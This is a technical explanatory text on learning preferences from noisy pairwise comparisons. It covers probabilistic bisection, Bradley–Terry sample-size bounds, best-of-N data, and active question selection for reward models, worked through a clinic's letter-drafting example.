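In the experiments by Robertson and colleagues, one simulated expert gave the wrong answer with probability 1/4. The learner had a pool of 10,000 artificial cases but could ask about only 30. To get a case with a particular risk, it picked at random from the 20 closest matches. Over 30 runs, its error fell faster than that of a learner that passively observed decisions, although the paper shows this only in graphs.

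They also used the breast cancer dataset, which has 569 cases and 30 features. Here the simulated decision-makers saw only some of the features. The table gives the average error in the recovered threshold.

| Features used | Passive, 15 answers | Passive, 30 answers | Active, 15 answers | Active, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
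| 30 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

Active questioning reduced the error by roughly 60% to 75%, but doubling the number of answers helped noticeably in only one of the three active cases. This is likely because such a small dataset contains few patients near any given risk, and asking more questions doesn't add any. The remaining error is substantial. If a doctor's true threshold is 0.125, an error of 0.047 means the estimate of her ratio could be about 5 or about 12.

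The researchers estimated the "true" threshold in this test by applying the passive method to the full training set. Robertson and colleagues name the lack of human participants as their main limitation.

### Crowd workers counting dots

*A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) applies probabilistic bisection to comparisons between two candidate values, one on either side of the current median. For example, a manager might say whether $52,000 or $41,000 is the more plausible price for an electric car. People will guess if the values are too close together, but the values should not always be as far apart as possible, because two absurd values can also be hard to compare.

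Unlike Frazier and colleagues, they limit the number of repeats. If the answers are still too evenly split at the limit, the algorithm stops and returns the current value, on the grounds that it must be close to the right one. The number of comparisons needed depends on how quickly reliability falls near the target. In their model, the perceived difference between the options is at least proportional to d^κ, where d is the distance from the target. If reliability stays at or above some fixed level greater than one half, the number of comparisons grows roughly with log(1/ε). Otherwise it may grow with ε^(−2κ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the error ε tenfold would then take 100 times as many comparisons if κ = 1, but only about 4.5 times as many if κ = 0.33.

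To estimate κ for real people, Cao and Bayati asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge the number of dots in a square. One group chose which of two numbers was closer to the true count, and another group gave their own number. In one example, the square had 32 dots and the options were 35 and 55. The study used 50 tasks and collected 500 answers.

The average estimate of κ was 0.328, and the direct guesses had a standard deviation of 29.7. Cao and Bayati then simulated the bisection using these values. For the same number of answers, the bisection's error was 16% to 45% of the error from direct guesses. They calculate that direct guessing would need about 5 to 40 times as many answers to match the bisection's precision.

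These results are less impressive than they look. At the average estimates, the chance of a correct comparison is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.132·d^0.328))

where d is the distance between the true number and the midpoint of the two options. When the midpoint is 10 dots off, this is only 57%. The comparisons came out ahead largely because the direct guesses were so poor, with a typical error almost as large as the number of dots in the example. A few wild guesses could have caused this, in which case taking the median guess might have closed much of the gap.

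The estimate of κ is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.25, and it depends on the task. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons*, workers judged the areas of polygons, and κ was 0.095. Cao and Bayati did not run the bisection live because each question would have depended on the previous answers and the study would have been expensive. The simulation therefore assumes that people would keep answering according to the fitted curve as the questions became harder.

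A separate simulation suggests that well-chosen questions can partly make up for unreliable answers. Cao and Bayati had a simulated judge compare predictions of how much money crowdfunding projects would raise. With 100 answers in total, replacing ten direct labels with comparisons increased the share of variation explained (R²) by 0.071. When the judge was 25 times noisier, the gain was still 0.069, because the algorithm chose projects on which the two sets of predictions were far apart. With 500 answers, however, the comparisons made the predictions slightly worse than labels alone.

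### When the assumed reliability is wrong

Overestimating reliability is much more dangerous than underestimating it. Each correct answer multiplies the density at the true threshold by 2p, and each wrong one by 2(1 − p). If the doctor gets 14 of 20 answers right, for example, the reliability is 0.7.

| Assumed reliability | Density at the true threshold after 20 answers, relative to the start |
|---|---|
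| 0.60 | 3.4 times |
| 0.70 | 5.2 times |
| 0.80 | 3.0 times |
| 0.90 | 0.24 times |
| 0.95 | 0.008 times |

A learner that assumes a reliability of 0.6 still moves towards the truth, but more slowly than one that assumes 0.7. At 0.9 or above, the true threshold becomes less plausible as answers come in. The median may then keep jumping, or the belief may narrow around the wrong value. This is why Frazier and colleagues update with a reliability below the one their test guarantees.

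The clinic can check its assumption by asking about pairs of patients with nearly the same risk. If mistakes are independent, the doctor's two answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% at a reliability p of 0.9 but only 58% at 0.7. Her answers should also contradict the final estimate about as often as the assumed reliability predicts. At an assumed reliability of 0.95, that is about one answer in 20, so six in 20 would be a clear warning.

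Reliability can also be learned during the search. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) proposes a version that does not need the error rate in advance. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, allow reliability to vary with location and estimate it from batches of repeated questions.

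The clinic can plot the share of yes answers against patients' risk to see whether mistakes cluster near the threshold. With a constant 10% error rate, the share stays near 10% below the threshold and jumps to 90% above it. If mistakes cluster, the share rises gradually from near 0% to near 100%.

When wrong answers cluster near the threshold, they usually affect the stated precision more than the estimate. Suppose the doctor is right 95% of the time on clear cases, but only 55% of the time within 0.03 of her threshold. Most of the search's questions will soon be about patients in that range. If the assumed reliability is 0.8 and she gets 11 of 20 right, the density at her exact threshold falls to about 5% of its previous value. The median may still be within 0.03 of the truth, but the belief will look far more precise than it should.

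Gretta and Price show that in such cases the search can move among several nearly correct thresholds without settling on one. They therefore run a second, smaller search over the thresholds it visited, a guaranteed share of which are good enough. A clinic could instead report the range of thresholds where the doctor's answers are close to evenly split. Any threshold in that range should be acceptable to her.

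None of these checks can detect a consistent mistake, such as misperceiving risks. If the doctor says no to most patients at 15% because she misperceives their risk, her answers will agree with each other, and repeating the questions will only make the learner more certain that her threshold is above 15%.

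## How many comparisons a fixed dataset must contain

In the last three sections, the clinic chose which comparisons to ask for. Often the comparisons already exist, and the clinic can only decide whether they are enough. Suppose the clinic uses software to draft letters that explain test results, and its staff have already compared thousands of pairs. The clinic has measured d = 10 qualities of each letter, such as length, reading level and how clearly the letter states the next step. The metric is linear, so the clinic has ten weights to learn.

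### Fitting the weights

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model it has three steps:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected letter's ten measurements from the preferred letter's. The result is a list of differences, xᵢ.
2. For any candidate weights w, the weighted sum w·xᵢ is the preferred letter's lead. The model gives the recorded answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)).
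3. Choose the weights that minimise Σ log(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)), which also maximises the product of these probabilities.

This is logistic regression without an intercept, so ordinary statistical software can fit it. To check this by hand, suppose the two letters in each pair differ in only one quality, always by one unit, and staff prefer the letter with more of it in 73 of 100 pairs. The estimated weight is log(73/27), or 0.99, with a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27), or 0.23. Four times as many answers would halve the standard error.

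The total error grows with the number of weights, d. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) restates the classical result that the spread of the estimates approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, a measure of how much each answer reveals. An answer with probability p contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the choice is a toss-up. If most choices are close to toss-ups, the mean squared error is about 4d/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

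Sometimes no finite estimate exists. If some set of weights explains every answer, as would happen with perfectly consistent staff, multiplying those weights by ten makes the answers even more probable, so no finite weights fit best. Chardon and colleagues trace the problem to having many weights relative to the number of comparisons and to very consistent answers, two causes that reinforce each other. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) describes a sharp threshold when the numbers of weights and comparisons are both large. An estimate almost always exists on one side of the threshold and almost never exists on the other. The usual remedy is to limit the size of the weights.

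When answers are more consistent, the direction of the weights is easier to learn but their overall size is harder to learn, and the fitted probabilities tend to be overconfident. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on how noisy the staff's answers are. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) finds three regimes for the required sample size, at high, moderate and low noise.

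### What the error bound measures

The classical result holds only as n becomes very large. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound for any n. If the pairs vary in every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where ŵ contains the estimated weights, w* contains the true ones, and C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

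The left side is not the ordinary distance between the two sets of weights. It is the typical error in the predicted lead, over the pairs in the dataset:

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ = √((1/n)·Σ((ŵ − w*)·xᵢ)²)

An error of 0.1 means predicted leads on pairs like these are typically off by 0.1, which changes the predicted probability for a close pair by about 2.5 percentage points.

Now suppose both letters in every pair have the same length. The weight on length then never affects a lead, so every value of it fits the data equally well, and more pairs of this kind would not help. The error on the left side of the bound also stays the same however wrong the weight is. To cover such cases, the full bound adds a small term based on B, an assumed limit on the size of the weights. In a direction without data, the bound guarantees nothing beyond this assumed limit.

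Partial overlap between qualities also increases the number of comparisons needed. Suppose longer letters are nearly always more detailed, so that the differences in length and detail between the letters in a pair have a correlation of 0.95. The pairs then have only 5% of the variation they would have with uncorrelated qualities in the direction that separates the two weights, so learning how staff trade length against detail takes about 20 times as many comparisons.

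γ is the information in the most one-sided comparison that the assumptions allow. If G is the largest possible lead, then γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^−G), which is close to 0.25 for near-even answers, 0.105 for G = 2 and 0.018 for G = 4. The lemma sets G to L·B, where L limits the size of an option's measurements. The measurements of two options can differ by up to 2L, so 2LB is the safer value. Zhu and colleagues use it in a later version for rankings.

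That later version matters because developers often have annotators rank several outputs and then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of five letters gives ten pairs, but n in the bound is the number of rankings, so a clinic that used the number of pairs would overstate its evidence.

A small typical error does not guarantee a good choice. In an example with four options, Zhu and colleagues show that picking the option with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. An option that appears in few comparisons can get a high score by luck, and picking the highest score favours such options. They instead judge each option by the lowest score that is plausible given the data. In the same example, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

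### A budget for ten weights

Suppose the ten qualities vary independently across pairs, each with a variance of 1, and most answers are close to 50–50. A typical error of ε then requires 4d/n = ε², so the dataset needs n = 4d/ε² comparisons.

| Target error ε | Comparisons, 10 weights | Comparisons, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 16,000 | 160,000 |

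Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes four times as many comparisons. At a hypothetical 30 seconds each, the work for ten weights would grow from 33 hours to 133. Few clinics would need the smaller error, because if the true weights form a vector of length 1, a metric learned with an error of 0.1 ranks only about 3% of random pairs differently from the true one.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The 4,000 is based on the average error, and a 95% guarantee would require about 12,800 under the tail bound that Chardon and colleagues quote. If every answer were 90:10 instead of near even, the average-error figure would rise to about 11,100. The bound by Zhu and colleagues gives 20,800 × C² for near-even answers and 118,000 × C² when leads can reach 2, because it treats every comparison as if it were the least informative. A clinic could reasonably plan for between 4,000 and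 13,000 comparisons, then hold some back and check whether predictions on them are still improving.

### A separate score for each letter

If the clinic has not measured any qualities, it can instead fit one score per letter. It then learns about a pair of letters only through chains of comparisons that link them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, describe this with an electrical analogy in which every comparison is a resistor of one ohm between two letters. For m letters, the error in the estimated gap between letters i and j is at most of the order of

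√(R(i,j)·log m) + (log m)²/λ₂

R(i,j) is the resistance between letters i and j across the whole network. The spectral gap λ₂ is small when a group of letters has few links to the rest.

Fifty direct comparisons between two letters give a resistance of 1/50, or 0.02. If staff instead compared each of them 50 times with a third letter, the resistance would be 0.04. Extra routes between the two letters lower the resistance. Suppose two branches of the clinic each compared their own letters thousands of times, but only 100 comparisons paired a letter from one branch with a letter from the other. However many more comparisons each branch makes among its own letters, the resistance between letters from different branches cannot fall below 0.01, so with near-even answers the typical error in the gap is at least about 0.2.

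But staff do not have to compare every pair. If pairs are chosen at random, Han and colleagues require the expected number of opponents per letter to grow faster than (log m)², where m is the number of letters. Ignoring constants, this benchmark for 1,000 letters is about 48 opponents each, or 24,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs.

### If the noise has another shape

These results assume Bradley–Terry noise. Ge and colleagues extend the maximum-likelihood bound to some other noise curves, provided the curve is known.

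When staff never err, predicting their answers takes few comparisons, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is now the share of new pairs on which the prediction is wrong. Halving ε only doubles the number of comparisons needed.

Ordinary noise removes that guarantee. Under the Bradley–Terry model and most common alternatives, the chance of a mistake approaches one half as the gap between two items shrinks, so a dataset of near ties can be almost uninformative. If one letter leads by 0.01, staff prefer it 50.25% of the time, and identifying the better letter with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 answers. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can predict efficiently for every possible source of pairs.

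This is consistent with the bound by Zhu and colleagues, which measures errors in the lead. Ge and colleagues count calling a near tie the wrong way as a full error, but such a mistake barely changes the lead. The error in the lead usually matters more to a clinic that wants good letters. Efficient prediction also becomes possible again if the pairs are spread out enough that near ties are not too common, though the number of comparisons proven to suffice is a polynomial that may be large.

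Even error-free answers may give no information about the weights, as in the earlier example where one option in each pair is better on every quality. A learner that chooses the questions can avoid this problem by making sure that the pairs vary in every direction. Without errors, searching for one weight at a time takes on the order of d·log(√d/ε) answers. However, someone must produce options with the qualities the learner specifies, which may be difficult for letters.

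With noise, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Ge and colleagues conclude that this needs far fewer answers than maximum likelihood on fixed data, but their own theorem does not support the claim. Near the end of the search, the better option wins with a probability only about ε/(4√(d − 1)) above one half. The number of repeats grows with the inverse square of that margin, which is 16(d − 1)/ε². This is the same order, d/ε², as for a fixed dataset with well-spread pairs. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the proven benefit of choosing is therefore coverage, and not a faster rate. (Choosing pairs by how much they reveal, which the next section covers, can still lower the constants.)

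### When Bradley–Terry is false

Suppose staff prefer letter A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 70%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the fit then returns the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

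The weighting has practical consequences. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the letters equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If A against B appears eight times as often as either other pair, the fit ranks A first, C second and B third:

| Pair | True probability | Fit, equal numbers | Fit, A–B eight times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 70% | 50% | 66% |
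| B preferred to C | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| C preferred to A | 70% | 50% | 42% |

The staff's preferences are the same in both datasets, but the clinic would learn a different metric from each. More comparisons in the same proportions would only make the clinic more certain of the metric it had learned.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences, some of which followed the model and some of which did not. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that did not, even though the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases.

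They also give a condition that makes the model exactly right. For each request, the process that creates the data must draw the preferred and rejected outputs independently. A dataset violates this condition if someone wrote each preferred letter by editing the rejected one. The violation is a reason to suspect that the model doesn't fit, but it doesn't prove it, because dependent data can still have Bradley–Terry probabilities.

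### Margin and connectivity

In the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed depends partly on the margin, which is the true gap in score between two options. A learned metric orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating that gap is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in later use. It is the lowest ratio, over any two candidate metrics, of their squared disagreement on the training pairs to their squared disagreement on the test pairs. If it is close to zero, two metrics can agree almost completely on the training pairs and still conflict in use. For a linear metric, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the training pairs' covariance matrix after rescaling by the test pairs' covariance. In the example of length and detail,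 it would be 0.05 if the two qualities vary independently in use. For separate scores, it reduces to the spectral gap of the comparison network, up to scaling.

Their bound on the squared error in the gaps is proportional to 1/(connectivity × √n). If the error shrank at exactly this rate, halving the typical error would require 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times under the linear bound. The rate is slower because the theorem covers any bounded class of scoring functions, including neural networks. The number of comparisons actually needed may be smaller.

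Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. Using measurements from a language model, they trained four linear metrics, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
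| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so their pairs cover general instructions poorly. SHP had narrower margins but better coverage, and it outperformed both. Four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The test labels came from a separate reward model, so some of the differences may reflect whose preferences each dataset contains. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

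### Picking the best of several

The clinic can change both the margins and the connectivity by changing how it generates pairs. In best-of-N data, software drafts N letters, an annotator picks the best one, and the clinic pairs it with either the worst of the others or one chosen from them at random. An ordinary comparison is the case N = 2. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity.

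The effect is easiest to calculate in a variant where the software draws the rejected letter separately. In this variant, a letter that is better than a share F of all drafts has a learned score of (N − 1)·log F plus a constant, provided that no single draft is common.

| N | Learned gap between a letter at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th | Pairs in which both letters are below the median |
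|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.0008% |

At N = 16, the dataset contains almost no information about how to order two mediocre letters. The gaps between learned scores also depend on N, even though the annotator's standards stay the same. The theory assumes that the annotator always identifies the best letter, so with enough data the learned scores put letters in the right order, but they do not reveal her weights. When the rejected letter comes from the same N drafts, the Bradley–Terry model is generally false, but as N grows, the fit approaches that of the corresponding version that draws the rejected letter separately.

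In simulations, a large N was better for small datasets and a small N for large ones. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and unlike in the simulations, the larger N never became worse than the smaller one as the dataset grew. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may have mattered less on UltraFeedback because the test pairs did not cover all kinds of responses evenly.

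They recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, arguing that log₂N comparisons are enough to find the best of N. But a knockout tournament takes log₂N rounds and N − 1 comparisons, because every letter except the winner has to lose once. The 2,048 best-of-16 pairs would then take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 that N = 2 requires. The recommendation makes sense only if an annotator can pick the best option at a glance, which may be possible with images. The clinic's annotator would have to read 16 letters, so ordinary pairs are the better choice there.

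Changing the drafts may take less effort. The gap between two letters widens when more drafts fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while generating more high-scoring ones reduced it, probably because the metric was tested on separating harmful responses from acceptable ones.

### Rates for each protocol

In this table, ε is the target error for the quantity in the last column. All rates omit constants, and the rows for fixed pairs assume independent answers.

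| Protocol | Main assumptions | Comparisons needed | What the rate guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, d weights, maximum likelihood | Bradley–Terry noise, bounded leads | d/ε² | Leads on pairs like those in the data; the weights too, if the pairs vary in every direction |
| Fixed pairs, no errors | Linear metric | d/ε | Share of new answers predicted correctly, but not the weights |
| Fixed pairs, general noise | Well-spread pairs, few near ties | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Share of new answers predicted correctly |
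| Fixed pairs, one score per option | Bradley–Terry noise, well-connected network of m options | Enough to bring the resistance down to ε²/log m | The gap between two given options |
| Fixed pairs, any bounded scoring function | Bradley–Terry noise, known connectivity λ | 1/(λ²ε⁴) | Gaps on the test pairs |
| Best-of-N pairs | Annotator always finds the best option | No single rate, as N changes both margin and connectivity | The order of the options, but not the weights |
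| Chosen questions, no errors | Learner can create any option | d·log(√d/ε) | The weights |
| Chosen questions, repeated | Bradley–Terry noise, learner can create any option | At least d/ε² with the proven method | The weights |

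## Choosing which comparison to ask next

The clinic could need thousands of comparisons to learn its ten weights, and some would add very little information. If staff have not made the comparisons yet, the clinic can use active learning, which means choosing each pair of letters based on the answers so far. For a single threshold, bisection does this by testing the median. Ten weights have no single median, so the learner scores every candidate pair and selects the one with the highest score.

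### How much one answer reveals

Most scores start from Fisher information. Let x be the list of differences between two letters' measurements, and p the chance that staff prefer the first letter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* sets out, the information that one answer gives about the weights is

p(1 − p)·xxᵀ

The matrix xxᵀ shows which weights the answer gives information about. If the letters differ only in clarity, by 2 units, the only nonzero entry is a 4 in the diagonal cell for clarity.

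The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.09 for a 90:10 choice. Suppose the first letter's true lead is 0.1 larger than the clinic believes. This raises p from 50% to 52.5% if the choice is even, but only from 90% to 90.9% if it is 90:10. Answers to even choices are noisier, but the shift in p is large enough that the clinic still learns more from them.

An even choice is more useful when it involves a real trade-off, for example with one letter much clearer and the other much shorter. Two identical letters also give an even choice, but x is then zero, so the answer provides no information.

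### The D-optimal rule

The learner also has to consider what it already knows. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of its uncertainty about the weights. Information adds up, so after one more comparison

Σ_new⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + p(1 − p)·xxᵀ

The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to the square root of Σ's determinant. By a standard result, the matrix determinant lemma, the new comparison divides this determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx. The D-optimal rule shrinks the region as much as possible by picking the pair with the largest

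log(1 + p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx)

In Stanford's notation, w is p(1 − p), so this becomes log(1 + w·xᵀΣx). The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the learner's prediction of the lead, so a pair scores well when the learner is unsure of the lead and the answer is sensitive to it.

Suppose the clinic has only two weights to learn. It estimates the weight on clarity at 1.1, with a variance of 1, and the weight on length at 0, with a variance of 0.1. It can ask about one of two pairs.

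| The letters differ in | p | p(1 − p) | xᵀΣx | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, by 2 units | 50% | 0.25 | 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 | log(1.10) = 0.10 |
| Clarity, by 2 units | 90% | 0.09 | 1 × 2² = 4 | log(1.36) = 0.31 |

The learner should ask about clarity, although it can largely predict the answer, because it already knows the weight on length quite well.

The size of the difference matters too. If the letters differed in clarity by 1 unit, the choice would be closer (75:25), but the score would fall to 0.17. At 4 units, the score would also be low, at 0.18, because the answer would be almost certain. For a single weight, the most informative lead is about 2.4, at which staff pick the better letter 92% of the time. In theory, then, near ties are the best choice among pairs with equally large differences, but if the clinic can make the letters more different, a larger difference can be more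 informative even though it makes the choice more lopsided.

### Volume removal and information gain

Another popular rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a question that splits the range in half but is almost impossible to answer.

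They recommend maximising mutual information instead:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the learner knew the weights, so it measures how hard the question is for the person. The table assumes that half of the plausible weights lead to one prediction and half to another.

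| Chance of preferring A, by each half | Volume-removal score | H(answer) | Average H(answer given weights) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (identical options) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% and 90% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score, although only two of them are informative. Entropy sampling, which picks the pair whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50, has the same weakness because it uses only the first term. The D-optimal rule avoids this weakness because it gives a pair of identical letters a score of zero. Once the learner knows the weights fairly well, the mutual information is about half of p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx in natural-log units, so the D-optimal and mutual-information rules usually agree.

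Bıyık and colleagues also tested the two rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions. Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop, by setting a minimum amount of information for each question and stopping when no question is expected to provide its minimum.

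### Designs fixed in advance

Sometimes the clinic can't update its model between questions, for instance if it sends all of them to an outside firm at once. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, address this case for ranked lists, in which the annotator puts several options in order. For each list i, they put the differences between its items into a matrix Aᵢ. They then choose how often to ask about each list, π(i), to maximise

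log det(Σ π(i)·AᵢAᵢᵀ)

where Σ here means a sum over lists. They prove that the same frequencies also minimise a worst-case measure of uncertainty over all the lists. An optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different lists for d weights. With ten weights, that is 55 lists, even if the clinic has drafted thousands.

Random selection can do badly when few lists contain information about a particular weight. If only one list in 1,000 varies the tone of the letters, a randomly selected question will test tone once in every 1,000 questions on average, whereas an optimal design will include such questions much more often.

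On 2,000 questions with two answers each, Mukherjee and colleagues' design needed 300 comparisons to do as well as random selection did with 1,000. They simulated the feedback with the same kind of model that the learner fitted, which favours any method based on that model. Their design leaves out p(1 − p) because p depends on the unknown weights. They also tried a more adaptive version but saw no benefit for pairs, so much of the gain may come from covering all the weights.

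If the clinic can form its own lists from 1,000 letters, it has about 166 million possible sets of three to choose from. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) extends the design to this many candidates with a randomised optimisation method.

### Does active selection beat random selection?

Results for language models are mixed, and the annotators in the following experiments were AI models. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applied the D-optimal rule to the last layer of a reward model. That layer computes a weighted sum of features, so the formula above applies directly. Across two datasets and three language models, two versions of the rule produced more accurate rankings of responses than the alternatives and varied less between runs. The method depends on the features being informative.

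In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers to label. They used the resulting data to train a reward model, and separately to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. The table shows improvements in benchmark scores over the starting model.

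| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

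Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. But InfoMax and DTS, two established active methods, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. DTS often paired two strong answers, which gave the model little to learn from. For reward models, InfoMax did slightly better than random selection, but Melikidze and colleagues consider a difference that small to be noise.

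*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement from active selection over random selection. Its active method chose the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The paper tested this on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, labelling new responses as training went on. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The method did help one weak model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

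Both DeltaUCB and the method that Oh and colleagues tested look for large gaps, so something else must explain their different results. The supply of responses may be the reason. Melikidze and colleagues could choose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, but Oh and colleagues drew every response from the model they were training. Choosing carefully helps less when the responses are all similar. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

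Selection also sometimes cannot help much even in theory. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) considers how to find out which of two generative models people prefer. If all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, no allocation of judgements does substantially better than using each kind in its natural proportion. Suppose the clinic compares two letter-writing programs, and staff prefer one of them 56% of the time. Detecting this preference takes about 730 judgements, however the clinic chooses the letters. Concentrating on some prompts helps only if they show a much larger difference than the rest, which a small pilot may reveal.

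### Near ties are hard for people

A rule that prefers even choices will ask people the questions they find hardest. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared AI reconstructions of scientific figures as editable slides. When they expressed a preference, it matched an automated judge's scores 72.4% of the time overall. The match fell to 58.2% when the scores were 2 to 5 points apart, and to 46.7% when they were less than 2 points apart. (Some of these mismatches may be the judge's mistakes.)

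The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will split about evenly on near ties, and the Fisher information already accounts for this noise. The noise becomes a problem when people's answers depend less on the true difference between the items than the model assumes.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this case. Suppose one letter is fluent but gives the wrong date for a follow-up appointment. Staff who read carefully would strongly prefer the other letter, but hurried staff may miss the mistake and split 50:50. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring a letter are

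η + β·Δ

where Δ is the lead that staff would give it after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the letter on the left. If η and β are known, the information that one answer gives about Δ is

β²·q(1 − q)

where q is the chance that they choose that letter. At full attention (β = 1), an even choice is worth 0.25. If β is 0.3, it is worth only 0.0225, a quarter as much as a 90:10 choice at full attention (0.09). An even choice is the better question only if β is above 0.6. If β is 0, the answers look like coin tosses and reveal nothing, but entropy sampling would still give the question its highest score.

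Asking fewer, clearer questions can therefore be better. Suppose that in the same total time, staff could answer 120 questions quickly, with β = 0.3, or 30 carefully, with β = 0.9. If the choices are about even, the quick answers contain 120 × 0.0225 = 2.7 units of information and the careful ones 30 × 0.2025 = 6.1. Since information grows with the square of β, spending four times as long on each question yields more information in total if it more than doubles β.

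These values of β are hypothetical. The clinic cannot estimate β from ordinary answers, because a 50:50 split could mean either that the letters are equally good or that staff missed the difference. To find out which, the clinic could show some evenly split pairs to other staff, with more time and the differences highlighted. If the split moves to 80:20, the first group probably missed the difference.

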